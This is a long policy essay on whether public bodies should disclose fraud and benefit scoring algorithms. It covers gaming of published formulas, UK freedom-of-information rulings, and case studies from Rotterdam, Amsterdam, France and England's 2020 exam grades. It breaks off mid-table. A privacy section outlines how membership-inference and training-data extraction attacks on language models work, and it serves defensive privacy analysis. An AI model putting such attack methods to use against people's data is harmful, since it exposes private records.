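Some changes people make to improve a score also change what it is meant to measure. A tenant who starts paying rent on time to improve a risk score becomes a lower risk, whereas a family that hides its television to look poorer is no poorer. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) uses a mathematical model of firms and their users to identify a broad set of conditions in which a firm gains by making its algorithm transparent, and some cases in which even its predictions improve. This could happen if the people who deserve a good score find it easiest to respond. For example, a benefits office could announce that it trusts claims with a certified payslip, which honest claimants can get more easily than fraudsters can. The result is theoretical, and a particular benefits score may not meet the conditions.

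It can also be hard to tell whether a score has got worse. Suppose officials check 150 flagged claims and find that 60 are fraudulent, a hit rate of 40%. After publication, half of those fraudsters avoid the flag, so officials find 30 frauds among 120 claims, or 25%. But if half of the honest claimants also drop the harmless habit that triggered the flag, officials find 30 frauds among 75 claims. The hit rate is 40% again, but officials now miss 30 more frauds than before. They would notice only if they also checked some unflagged claims at random. Random checks take staff time, but they also catch people who have learned the rule.

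### What happened in Colombia and Indonesia

In the 1990s Colombian officials began going door to door to ask families about their housing, schooling, income and possessions. A computer program turned the answers into a poverty score called SISBEN, from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that a sharp break in the distribution of scores emerged exactly at the threshold, around the time local officials received the formula.

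The study's 2010 draft, which uses records for about 18 million people, reports that municipal officials received the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet some time after July 1997. The break appeared in 1998 and grew until 2003. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which a low score brought no benefit, showed no such break.

The researchers also found about 415,000 people in families whose answers were almost identical to those of other families in the same municipality and month. Of these people, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality had supposedly interviewed some 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods in a single day. All of them had the same score of 31, the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry clerk.

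Applicants could hardly have arranged this among themselves. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, and there were signs that it was smaller where more people read newspapers or belonged to community organisations. Camacho and Conover focus on politicians who lowered scores to win votes, but they also mention stories of families hiding possessions and borrowing children.

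SISBEN is good evidence that a known formula and a sharp threshold can invite cheating, but weaker evidence against publication, because the cheats were insiders who controlled the data. Local politicians were timing interviews around elections before they had the formula. People were also learning in those years that they needed a low score and not just an interview, so the release may not explain the whole break. The formula also helped researchers investigate the cheating. They used it to recalculate the scores and found that few officials had overwritten the final number, so most of the manipulation was in the answers.

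Indonesia's government also scores households by their possessions, and tells everyone the questions but not the formula. In 2015 it surveyed 25 million households to do this. For *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, an experiment on applicants, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) got the government to vary the questions at random across all 34 provinces. Some provinces asked about flat-screen televisions and others about the number of rooms. In a separate random split, some asked about mobile phone SIM cards and others about toilets.

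About six months later, households in the television provinces were 15% less likely to report owning a flat-screen television in a separate national survey. Only about 11% of households had one, so the drop was less than two percentage points. Sales figures from retailers showed no fall, and Banerjee and colleagues estimate that at least 96% of the drop came from changes in reporting rather than ownership. A year later the difference had disappeared. The questions on rooms, SIM cards and toilets had no detectable effect on what people reported.

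People are evidently more willing to lie about owning a television than to go without one. They can change their real behaviour when a rule is simple and the stakes are high. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of England and Scotland, which once taxed houses by their windows, leading owners to board them up. But the Indonesian results suggest that publishing a list of 30 or so variables would do limited damage, particularly if officials can check the answers. They are weaker evidence about publishing weights, because the households never learned the formula.

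### How British authorities have used the fraud exemption

Section 31 of the UK's Freedom of Information Act lets a public body withhold information if its release would harm, or would be likely to harm, the prevention of crime, the collection of tax or immigration control. The body has to show a causal link between the release and real harm. It also has to pass the public interest test, as it does for commercial harm under section 43. American federal law has a similar exemption for investigators' techniques.

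British tribunals have not always required much evidence of harm from disclosure. The Home Office uses a computer model with eight criteria to decide which couples to investigate for a sham marriage. In 2020 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, asked for documents listing the criteria. The Home Office eventually disclosed three: the registrar's observations of the couple, how many trips they had taken together and the age gap between them. It also released a graph showing that the model failed 20–25% of couples with a Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian partner, compared with about 10% of those with an Indian partner.

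The First-tier Tribunal's *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023) records evidence from two professors. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist, explained that a list of variables is enough to look for direct discrimination, and that outcome figures for each group can reveal signs of indirect discrimination. Neither test needs the weights. Joseph Tomlinson, a public lawyer, wanted the tribunal to assess each criterion separately. He pointed out that the Home Office had disclosed three criteria even though all three could in theory be gamed.

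The charity lost, and lost again in the Upper Tribunal in *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024). The judge held that the lower tribunal could rely on the Home Office's reasoned opinion without needing past examples of gaming or going through the criteria one at a time. The judge also thought the professors had paid too little attention to organised criminals, who could choose couples to suit the criteria. That is a reasonable worry about a list of eight items. But the judge was deciding only whether the lower tribunal had made a legal error, so the ruling is not evidence that gaming would happen.

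A different panel was stricter with the tax authority, HMRC. Tom Elsbury, who runs a business advising on tax relief for research, asked in December 2023 whether HMRC staff were using language models on claims for that relief. HMRC twice said that it held the information but would not release it, then refused to confirm or deny that it held any. In the First-tier Tribunal's *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), the judges compared this change to trying "to force the genie back in its bottle". They found the risk of extra fraud "unsubstantiated and unevidenced", and thought that secrecy might be putting honest companies off claiming. The ruling required HMRC to say whether it held the information, but left it free to give new grounds for refusing to release it.

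The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most benefits, has refused requests of this kind. In April 2022 Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch asked for its data protection assessments of profiling and machine learning used against fraud. The DWP had five and at first refused to release any of them. It released redacted versions in February 2023, after one of the Information Commissioner's staff had visited to look at the assessments, and disclosed more during a hearing in May 2024. By then, most of the assessment covering its fraud model for Universal Credit advances (early payments to new claimants) was public.

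In March 2026 the First-tier Tribunal let the DWP keep the rest secret. It accepted that criminals could use details of the systems, although nothing in the DWP's two examples of convicted gangs suggested that the gangs had used such information. It also criticised the assessments for describing risks poorly, and gave the department's opinion little weight. Most of the remaining redactions had little to do with AI or bias. The DWP may well have been right about those passages, but it had at first used them as a reason to withhold everything. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns that concerns about gaming can mask self-serving motives. Until someone reads the documents, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a refusal reflects a real concern about gaming or self-interest.

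The ICO has often accepted the fraud argument. The ICO (2024) let the DWP withhold details of its machine learning models for Universal Credit fraud, and the ICO (2026) let it withhold guidance on fraud investigations. The DWP has also withheld information for other reasons. When someone asked about the risk model for advances, it first cited fraud and then the cost of answering, and the ICO (2023) accepted the cost argument. The DWP also withheld a list of the AI tools it planned to put on the government's transparency site, because it intended to publish the information later, but the ICO (2025) ordered it to release the list.

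Solicitors Journal's *Lotz v Information Commissioner* reports a July 2026 ruling on the algorithm that decided when people had to move from older benefits to Universal Credit. The department held the information, although the Commissioner had found otherwise. But extracting the code alone would have taken an estimated 70 hours of staff time, and the limit for a request is 24. A department that had documented this information when it built the system could not have relied on that limit.

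The amounts at stake can be modest. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the DWP said its advances model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff reviewed and rejected. If publication had made the model useless, the direct loss would have been under £1.7 million a year. The department says its wider controls indirectly prevented much more fraud, and nobody knows how many people the model deterred.

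In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked the DWP how many claims its AI models had referred for investigation, how many referrals proved correct, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic (such as sex or race). These figures would give a fraudster almost no help in avoiding a flag. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the department's reply, which gave no figures and said that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the DWP was testing a model to pick claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Both statements can be true, since a review is not a fraud investigation.

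### What a published model can reveal about people

The privacy risk depends on the kind of model. A points table fitted to 750,000 cases reveals practically nothing about any one of them. A decision tree can reveal more if one of its branches ends with only one person's case. The risk is clearest for tabular foundation models, which use past cases to make each forecast. A public body could publish the network and withhold the cases, but nobody could reproduce its scores without them.

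Membership inference is an attack used to find out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. If a police force trained its model only on people in custody, a successful attack reveals that the person was once in custody. The attack works because models tend to give the true outcome a higher probability in cases they were trained on. The attacker, who must already know most of the person's details, trains many similar models, half of them with the record and half without. Suppose the models with the record give the true outcome a probability of about 95%, and the others about 70%. If the published model gives 94%, the record was probably in its training data.

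An attack can be poor on average and still expose some people. Suppose 1,000 out of 10,000 people were in the training data, and an attack picks out 5% of them and wrongly picks out 0.1% of the rest. It misses 950 of the 1,000. But it picks out 50 people correctly and only 9 wrongly, so about 85% of the people it picks out were in the data.

In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues tested a strong version of this attack on language models with up to a billion weights. It did better than chance, which is an AUC of 0.5, but stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions. Small models trained repeatedly on a small set of records are generally easier to attack, and a public body's own model may well be like this.

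Memorisation is more serious, because the attacker does not need the record beforehand. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early language model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data, some with people's names, phone numbers and addresses. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that a version of Llama with 70 billion weights had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book, though the models they tested had not memorised most books. A case file might appear in the training data only once, far less often than a famous novel, but the risk increases if a council trains a language model further on its own case files repeatedly.

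In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's data protection authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant. Publishing the weights of a model that fails this test could amount to publishing personal data.

The OAC avoided most of these problems because it was built from counts that the census offices had already altered and released, not from individual records. Anyone who attacked the classification could recover at most tables that were already public.

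Counts can still reveal personal data. If one table shows 12 benefit claimants in an area, and another that leaves out one single-person household shows 11, readers can work out that the person in that household is a claimant. The US Census Bureau tested the risk of combining tables on a large scale, using its own 2010 tables to reconstruct individual records. By matching these with commercial data, it correctly identified about 17% of the population. Critics replied that random guessing would reproduce many of the records, but the Bureau still changed its method for protecting personal data in 2020.

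Tables of outcomes for each class need similar care. The police force in the earlier example could safely publish that 30 of the 250 women in its high band reoffended. But if it split them by age and town, it might reveal that the only woman over 60 in one town had reoffended. The usual safeguards are to leave out small numbers or round them. Rounding to the nearest five would not change the 30 or the 250, but it would turn 3 out of 12 into 5 out of 10, doubling the rate from 25% to 50%. These safeguards therefore make the treatment of small groups, which is already hard to assess, even harder to assess.

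Differential privacy, the method the Census Bureau adopted, adds random noise and gives a mathematical guarantee. For any possible result:

P(result with the person's record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by at most about 11% when ε = 0.1, and by a factor of up to 2.7 when ε = 1. For a simple count, the standard method adds an average error of 1/ε, which is 10 under the stronger guarantee (ε = 0.1) and 1 under the weaker one (ε = 1). An error of 10 matters little in a count of 3,000 but makes a count of 12 useless.

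Developers can train a whole model with differential privacy by limiting the influence of each record and adding noise at every step. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights trained this way from the start. Google's tests detected no memorisation, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee covers each short stretch of text separately, so it is weaker for a person whose details appear in many documents.

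A public body can avoid this loss of accuracy by keeping the weights private and letting approved researchers test the model on a secure computer. Statistical offices already give researchers access to individual census records this way. The researchers can publish their findings once staff have checked them for personal data, but everyone else has to rely on what those researchers chose to test.

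## What happened when scoring systems were opened to outsiders?

In a few cases, journalists, campaigners or the general public have been able to examine a public body's scoring system in detail. They found faults in most of these systems, but seldom by reading the weights alone.

### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model, built with help from the consulting firm Accenture, to choose which people on welfare to investigate for fraud. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* how the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed the model for an investigation it published with the magazine WIRED in 2023. The model gave each of the city's roughly 30,000 recipients a score from 0 to 1, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. Some only had to send in bank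 statements, while others reportedly had investigators in their homes counting toothbrushes.

Getting access took nearly two years. The city answered the first request with the code it had used to train the model, its own performance tests and a list of 315 variables ranked by importance. It handed over the trained model only after months of negotiation.

The list of variables was revealing even without the model. About 20 variables measured language, such as whether a person had passed the required Dutch test. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination. The system also used caseworkers' opinions. According to a WIRED article reprinted by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, one caseworker had written that a woman's clothing, make-up or hair was unsuitable for a job application. Race, ethnicity and place of birth were not on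 the list, so a reader checking only for those would have found nothing wrong.

The model combined 500 decision trees, far too many to read, so the reporters ran it. They made two copies of the city's data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared the scores. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score in the top tenth. In the same test, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to score in the top tenth as people with good Dutch. When the reporters changed several traits at once, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to score in the top tenth as a single Dutch man.

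Parents were over-represented in the top tenth by a factor of almost 1.7. But when the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other things that parents tend to have in common, such as having been in a relationship. The reporters needed realistic records as well as the model to discover this, and they got the records by accident. Rotterdam had refused to release its training data and sent charts instead, but the file behind the charts contained real people's records, without names or addresses.

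The records also showed that the model's training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size as the training data would have had about 880. Yet age was by far the model's most important variable, and younger people scored higher.

The city withheld which of these people had broken the rules, citing privacy. So the reporters could show that women scored higher than men, but not whether women and men with the same score broke the rules equally often. A table showing the share of women and men in each score band who broke the rules would have answered this without exposing anyone's record.

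In Rotterdam's own tests, the model performed 50% better than random selection. Random checks found a breach of the rules in about 21% of cases. If "50% better" refers to that rate, the model's rate would have been about 32%, and about two-thirds of the people it selected for investigation would have done nothing wrong.

Rotterdam had already paused the model in 2021, so the journalists did not stop it. According to a second article reprinted by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, outside auditors had found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and that some of the data could bias the results. Rotterdam accepted Lighthouse's findings but declined to share details of the replacement it was developing.

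### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Amsterdam was far more open. In January 2023 Lighthouse asked the city for similar material about Smart Check, a model for flagging welfare applications that needed investigation, and the city complied immediately. Lighthouse's results came out in June 2025. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is dated that month, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical account.

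Smart Check used only 15 variables, none of them gender or ethnic background. It was an explainable boosting machine, one of the additive models in which a reader can see a separate curve for each variable. The city wanted it to send fewer people for investigation than caseworkers did, while finding problems in a larger share of those cases. Before using it on anyone, the city tried it on past applications and had staff check the ones it flagged. The first version gave these results:

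| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows make the model look harsher on non-Dutch applicants, and the last makes it look harsher on Dutch ones. The measures conflict, as they did in the police example, because the two groups differed in how often they needed investigation. Dividing the second row by the third shows that 53% of Dutch applicants needed no investigation, compared with 40% of the others. This gap may reflect prejudice, since it depends on what city staff judged worth investigating.

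The city decided to equalise the second row, so that needless investigations would burden each group equally. It retrained the model, giving more weight to past cases of Western applicants who had needed investigation and non-Western applicants who had not. On the old applications, this removed most of the difference between the groups.

Amsterdam then used the new version on all incoming applications for about three months in 2023. (Lighthouse says the pilot ran from June to August, while the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists it as April to July.) The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. The number of investigations mostly rose, and the chance that one would find a problem hardly changed. The city dropped the project in late November 2023.

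Investigations probably rose because more than half of the cases in the model's training data had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7%. The model's scores therefore ran too high for the threshold the city had set, which a higher threshold would have fixed. Lighthouse Reports found no such simple explanation for the reversed bias.

This is the most useful of these cases because the model was about as readable as a machine-learning model can be, yet studying its 15 curves before the pilot would not have shown that it would wrongly flag more Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The city discovered this only when it counted the model's mistakes in live use.

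Amsterdam also found a way around the privacy problem that had stopped the reporters in Rotterdam. Lighthouse designed its own tests, and the city ran them on its computers and returned only totals for eight ways of grouping applicants. The totals showed that retraining had widened the gap in errors between full-time parents and everyone else. Outsiders have to trust the city under this arrangement, because it could invent the numbers. Amsterdam could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but Lighthouse saw no sign of tampering, and most of what it found matched the city's internal reports. Amsterdam may have tested so carefully because it expected outside scrutiny, or its careful testing may have made it willing to allow that scrutiny.

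### The French family benefits score

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, calculates more than 13 million scores a month to decide whose claims to check. In 2023 the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained old versions of the code, as Amnesty International's *France* (2024) recounts. According to a question in the Assemblée nationale, these versions added up coefficients between −0.81 and +0.89 and converted the total into a score from 0 to 1. CNAF would not release the version it was using at the time.

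In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. Ten more joined in January 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). On 15 January, while the case was still running, CNAF put a new model online with all its code and coefficients. Its press kit, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), presents the new model as more transparent.

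The campaigners' lawyer had gone through the new model by 30 January. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), the resulting brief to the court, lists the characteristics that raise or lower a household's score, with an odds ratio for each. (An odds ratio is e raised to the power of the coefficient.) CNAF scores the months for which its system used monthly income data with a separate model from the other months, so most characteristics have two ratios:

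| Characteristic | Without monthly income data | With monthly income data |
|---|---|---|
| In-work benefit above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| All benefits together above €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| A child over 19 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Two or more changes in entitlement to minimum income in two years | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Partner not working | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Income of twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |

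Odds ratios multiply, so a household's risk can rise quickly when several factors apply. If a household would otherwise have a 5% risk, or odds of 1 to 19, but gets more than €250 a month of in-work benefit and has one partner who doesn't work, the first model multiplies its odds by 2.7 × 1.3, or about 3.5. Its risk becomes 16%.

For a model like this, the published weights give campaigners most of what they want from them, because they show whether low-paid workers on benefits score higher than people on twice the minimum wage. The parties dispute whether that is lawful. CNAF argues that it needs these facts anyway to work out what people are owed. The campaigners reply that using a fact to calculate a benefit harms nobody, but using it to choose whom to investigate does. CNAF also concedes that its targeting falls more on low-income households "by construction". It targets overpayments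 because, according to minutes of its ethics committee published by CNAF (2025), 90% of underpayments are corrected over time but only 40% of overpayments are.

An internal CNAF study, which the campaigners also obtained, showed which groups received high scores, something the weights did not reveal. The agency's statisticians compared the households with the top 5% of scores with all households on benefits. Single parents, especially single mothers, were over-represented at the top, as were households where the claimant or partner came from outside the EU. The brief does not list nationality among the characteristics that raise the score, so a reader of that list could at most have suspected the effect. CNAF told the court that its own study was not reliable or significant. La Quadrature du Net replied that the study covered everyone on benefits in 2024, so sampling error was not a problem.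 That is a good answer on who gets high scores, but the comparison does not show whether checks on those households find more overpayments than checks on others would.

The disclosures also had gaps. The campaigners had the 2010, 2014 and new versions, but at the end of January they were still asking for the 2018 version, which CNAF was using when they sued. Even the new material needed careful reading. CNAF's explanatory note mentions student children, for example, but only the code shows that the rule applies to those over 16. Few people would have understood the code without the note.

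La Quadrature du Net welcomed the release but said that "transparency alone is not enough", and expected a hearing in the spring of 2026.

The variables and weights can be enough to discredit a still simpler score. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* concerns a Dutch scorecard that officials had used on hundreds of thousands of people on benefits. Reporters obtained the scorecard and found no proper backing for its risk factors or weights. It had been withdrawn nationally in 2020, but some municipalities were still using software that contained the same scoring. After the reporters contacted them, four said they would stop.

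Sweden's social insurance agency refused to disclose its fraud model, but in 2024 Lighthouse and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analysed results that an oversight body had collected. They found that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes.

### England's exam grades in 2020

The British government cancelled school exams in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, used a formula to set grades instead. The formula was not AI, but its release is the best-known British case of a public body publishing a scoring method in full. Ofqual released a report of more than 300 pages on 13 August, the morning pupils received their A-level results, which decide university places.

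Teachers had sent in a grade for each pupil and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. For most classes, Ofqual ignored the teachers' grades and calculated how many of each grade the school should get:

share of a grade = C + r(q − p)

C is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in recent years, q is the share of this year's pupils forecast to get it based on their earlier exams, and p is the same forecast for the past pupils. The term r is the proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier results could be matched.

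Suppose 20% of a school's history pupils usually get an A, the forecast share of As is 30% for this year's group and 25% for past groups, and r is 0.8. The school gets 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 24% As, so in a class of 25 the six highest-ranked pupils get an A and the seventh does not, however good her work was. If the formula produces one fail, the lowest-ranked pupil gets it.

Critics found several problems in the report within days. A brilliant pupil at a school that had never had a top grade was unlikely to get one. Percentages are unreliable for small classes, so Ofqual used the teachers' grades, which were usually more generous, for classes of about five or fewer, and combined them with the statistical model's grades for classes of up to about 15. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools.

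The accuracy figures troubled statisticians most. When Ofqual tried the formula on the 2019 results, it got roughly 60% of A-level grades exactly right, with large differences between subjects. Tom Haines, a machine-learning lecturer at the University of Bath, pointed out that even this figure overstated the formula's accuracy, because Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019 and had ranked those pupils by their actual exam marks. In 2020 it had to rely on teachers' guesses about who would have done better.

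On 17 August the government backed down and let pupils have their teachers' grades wherever these were higher. The report was not the only reason. The formula had lowered about 39% of the grades that teachers submitted, and pupils who had lost university places were protesting in the streets. Many pupils could also see that something had gone wrong because they knew what their teachers had predicted, whereas a person with a secret fraud score has no other assessment to compare it with.

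The timing probably mattered more than the amount of detail. In July, Parliament's Education Committee asked Ofqual to publish the model immediately so that people could examine it. The Royal Statistical Society had offered two experts in April, but they would not accept an agreement restricting what they could say in public. Even without the full method, Huy Duong, whose son was waiting for results, worked out from the information available that about 39% of grades would fall. The Guardian reported this six days before results day. If Ofqual had published the whole report in July, others could have spotted the small-class rule while there was still time to change it.

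### People who see the workings can still miss the mistake

The people who analysed these systems had expertise and time, and were looking for faults. But experiments suggest that showing the formula to an official who uses a score all day may not help.

In the best-known of these experiments, published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked a total of 3,800 online participants to estimate the prices of flats in New York with the help of a regression model. Some saw the model's variables and coefficients, while others saw only its prediction. The model used either two variables or eight.

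People who saw the coefficients of the two-variable model were better at predicting its price for a flat, but no better at following the model when its estimates were good. They were also worse at spotting a bad mistake. The model overpriced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it added a large amount for every bathroom. The formula on the screen showed the reason for this error, yet people who could see it corrected the price less than people who could not. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd flat. When they pointed out the unusual combination of rooms in a further experiment, the disadvantage disappeared.

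Similarly, in a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people who saw an AI system's explanations were more likely to accept its answer, whether or not the answer was right.

The participants were paid small amounts to price flats, and caseworkers might take more care because people's benefits are at stake. Still, the results suggest that officials given a table of weights can't be relied on to catch the errors. The results are much weaker evidence against publication, because a statistician who spends a week studying the same table is doing a different task from an official using it to decide a case.

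### Who reads the registers?

Few researchers have measured how many people read algorithm register entries or act on them. Much of the research has been about what people want from a register or whether it makes them trust the government.

In 2021, before the UK introduced its transparency form, the research firm BritainThinks asked a small group of members of the public about it. They wanted detailed information to be available, mainly so that experts and journalists could examine it for them. For a 2023 article, the Dutch researcher Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested how people reacted to a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the algorithm's decision increased trust more than making the algorithm accessible did. But trust is a doubtful measure of success, since a register could lead people to trust a bad score that nobody has checked.

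In *Dutch Comfort* (2021), Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen wrote that the early registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki covered a limited number of systems, and warned of "ethics theater".

The clearest recorded uses of registers are the British and Dutch counts described earlier, which showed how much was missing. These counts are useful, but they are evidence about the register rather than about any score in it. Smart Check's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register includes the number of data points and a note that an employee checks each result. Lighthouse needed the code, the documents and the error counts to learn anything about bias, and it got them by asking the city. The French coefficients were used within two weeks because 25 organisations were already in court and needed them.

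### The systems nobody opened

These cases don't show that most public scores are faulty, because journalists choose systems they already suspect, usually in welfare or policing, and rarely publish investigations that find nothing wrong. Lighthouse also tested all 315 of Rotterdam's variables. That many comparisons will produce some differences by chance, although the largest ones in Rotterdam were too big to dismiss as chance.

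The bias could also run in the opposite direction, because a city that agrees to share its model and code may be more careful than the ones that refuse. Lighthouse approached dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam gave it the model, the code and (by accident) the data. Public bodies have also found it easier to open systems they no longer use. Rotterdam handed over a model it had paused, and CNAF first released versions it had replaced years before.

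SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined data from several agencies to look for benefit and tax fraud, was never opened to outsiders. When asked for the risk model, the ministry answered that lawbreakers "would know exactly on which stored data they would have to concentrate", according to AlgorithmWatch's *High-Risk Citizens*. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, partly because nobody could verify how it worked. Outsiders never got the chance to find out whether it was better or worse than Rotterdam's system.

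Auditors with legal powers can access systems that journalists cannot. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that only three met all its basic requirements. The court chose systems with a real effect on people or businesses, so even its result is not a failure rate for government algorithms in general.

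## How could a disclosure requirement be written?

The proposal closest to the OAC's example comes from Singleton, in *The case for open geodemographics in public policy*, which the Geographic Data Service published in November 2025. He directs that service, which supplies the OAC, so he is partly asking other builders to do what his own already does. His four standards would apply to any geodemographic classification that government uses to allocate resources, target services or assess risk:

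- The builders fully document their data sources, how they transformed the variables, the classification algorithm and how they validated it.
- Public bodies keep enough technical skill to check the classifications they use.
- Someone assesses how the classification affects different groups' access to services and their outcomes.
- People can find out which class their home is in and how that influences the services they get.

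The list leaves out within-class variation, and it covers weights only if "classification algorithms" includes them. For an AI score, that phrase could also mean either the training code or the trained model. Rotterdam first released the code it had used to train its fraud model but not the trained model, and a city that did the same could say it had disclosed its algorithm. A rule for AI scores should therefore explicitly require public bodies to publish the trained model.

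The other standards need more detail too. Technical skill is little use to a council if its contract doesn't let it run the vendor's model. An assessment of a predictive score's effects has to include how often the predictions are wrong. Anyone can safely look up the class of a postcode, but a public body has to check who is asking before it reveals a personal score, and it may not want to reveal one if that would warn a suspected fraudster. Singleton proposes no exceptions for gaming, trade secrets or privacy, and a classification built from published census tables hardly needs them.

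He supports his standards with the British government's guide to checking the quality of analysis, which he says "demands" that analysis be repeatable, independent, grounded in reality, objective, uncertainty-managed and robust. But the current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), presents the six qualities only as a mnemonic that "may assist" analysts, and it defines "may" as marking a good idea that is neither mandatory nor advisory.

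The firmer rules in the AQuA Book are about checking. Someone independent of the analyst must check every piece of analysis, and a department stays accountable for work it commissions. Departments should also publish a list of their business-critical models at least once a year, but they can omit a model to protect commercial interests or because people might change their behaviour if they knew about it. Publishing the model itself is optional. A department could follow all this guidance and still use a secret fraud score, so Singleton's standards would need a separate rule.

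### Is publishing the code the right target?

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision process is fair. Even experts struggle to predict how a program will behave from its code. With machine learning, the code shows how the developers trained the model, not the resulting decision rule. A system that keeps updating itself may also have changed by the time anyone has reviewed the published code.

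People may also doubt that officials applied the published rule to them. If an office uses a lottery to choose whom to audit, an official could run the program several times and keep the result he liked best, and nobody could tell from the published code.

Kroll and colleagues think publication is often unnecessary because a public body can prove certain facts about a secret system mathematically. Before it scores anyone, the body puts the model file and a long random key through a hash function, a standard program that turns any file into a short string of characters:

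commitment = hash(model file, random key)

The body then publishes the string. In practice, nobody can work back from it to the model, and the body cannot find a different file that gives the same string. If a court later orders the body to hand over the model and the key, the court's expert can recompute the string and check whether the model has changed. Without the random key, an outsider could discover a secret whole-number threshold from 0 to 100 by hashing all 101 possibilities.

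A commitment alone doesn't show that the body used the model it committed to. To show that, the body can add a zero-knowledge proof, which lets people check that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The body commits separately to the model, a person's data and the score, then proves that the model gives that score for that data. It could also prove that the score would have been the same if the person's sex had been different.

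These methods show that everyone faced the same rule but, as Kroll and colleagues accept, they do not make the rule a good one. An employment service could prove that it had applied the Austrian equation correctly to everybody, including its deduction for women. In the AQuA Book's terms, the proof would verify the system (show that it matches its specification) but not validate it (show that it suits its purpose).

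Proofs for large models have also been slow to produce. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes. At that speed, proofs for 10,000 applications would take about 2,500 hours of computing. A public body could instead publish a commitment and let an auditor rerun a random sample of cases. This would take much less computing, but people would have to trust the auditor.

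Critics replied that counting outcomes remains essential, because bias often comes from society rather than the code, so no technical tool can rule it out in advance. Kroll and colleagues had also worried that American law might prevent a body from correcting a system after an audit found unequal results. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because they differed by race. The critics answered that the city had acted against identifiable people who had already taken the exam, whereas a body that revises a system for future cases does not act against identifiable people.

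Amsterdam's experience supports the critics' view that counting outcomes is valuable. The city documented its welfare model carefully, but the model showed bias in live use. Proof that the city had applied the model consistently would not have revealed that bias.

The argument against disclosing source code also applies less strongly to disclosing variables, weights and within-class variation. The Austrian coefficients, for example, were informative without any code. The argument also doesn't depend on AI being impossible to understand. Kroll (2018) argued in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that algorithms are fundamentally understandable.

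### Six ways to open a system

| Option | What it reveals | To whom | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Variables, trained model, thresholds, results and data | Everyone | Gaming, lost trade secrets, risk to personal data |
| Publication without bought data | The same, apart from data under licence | Everyone | Outsiders cannot rebuild the score |
| Working copy for testing | How the result changes when the facts change | Everyone, or approved testers | Testers need realistic cases |
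| Confidential inspection | Potentially everything | A regulator, auditor or court | The public has to trust the inspector |
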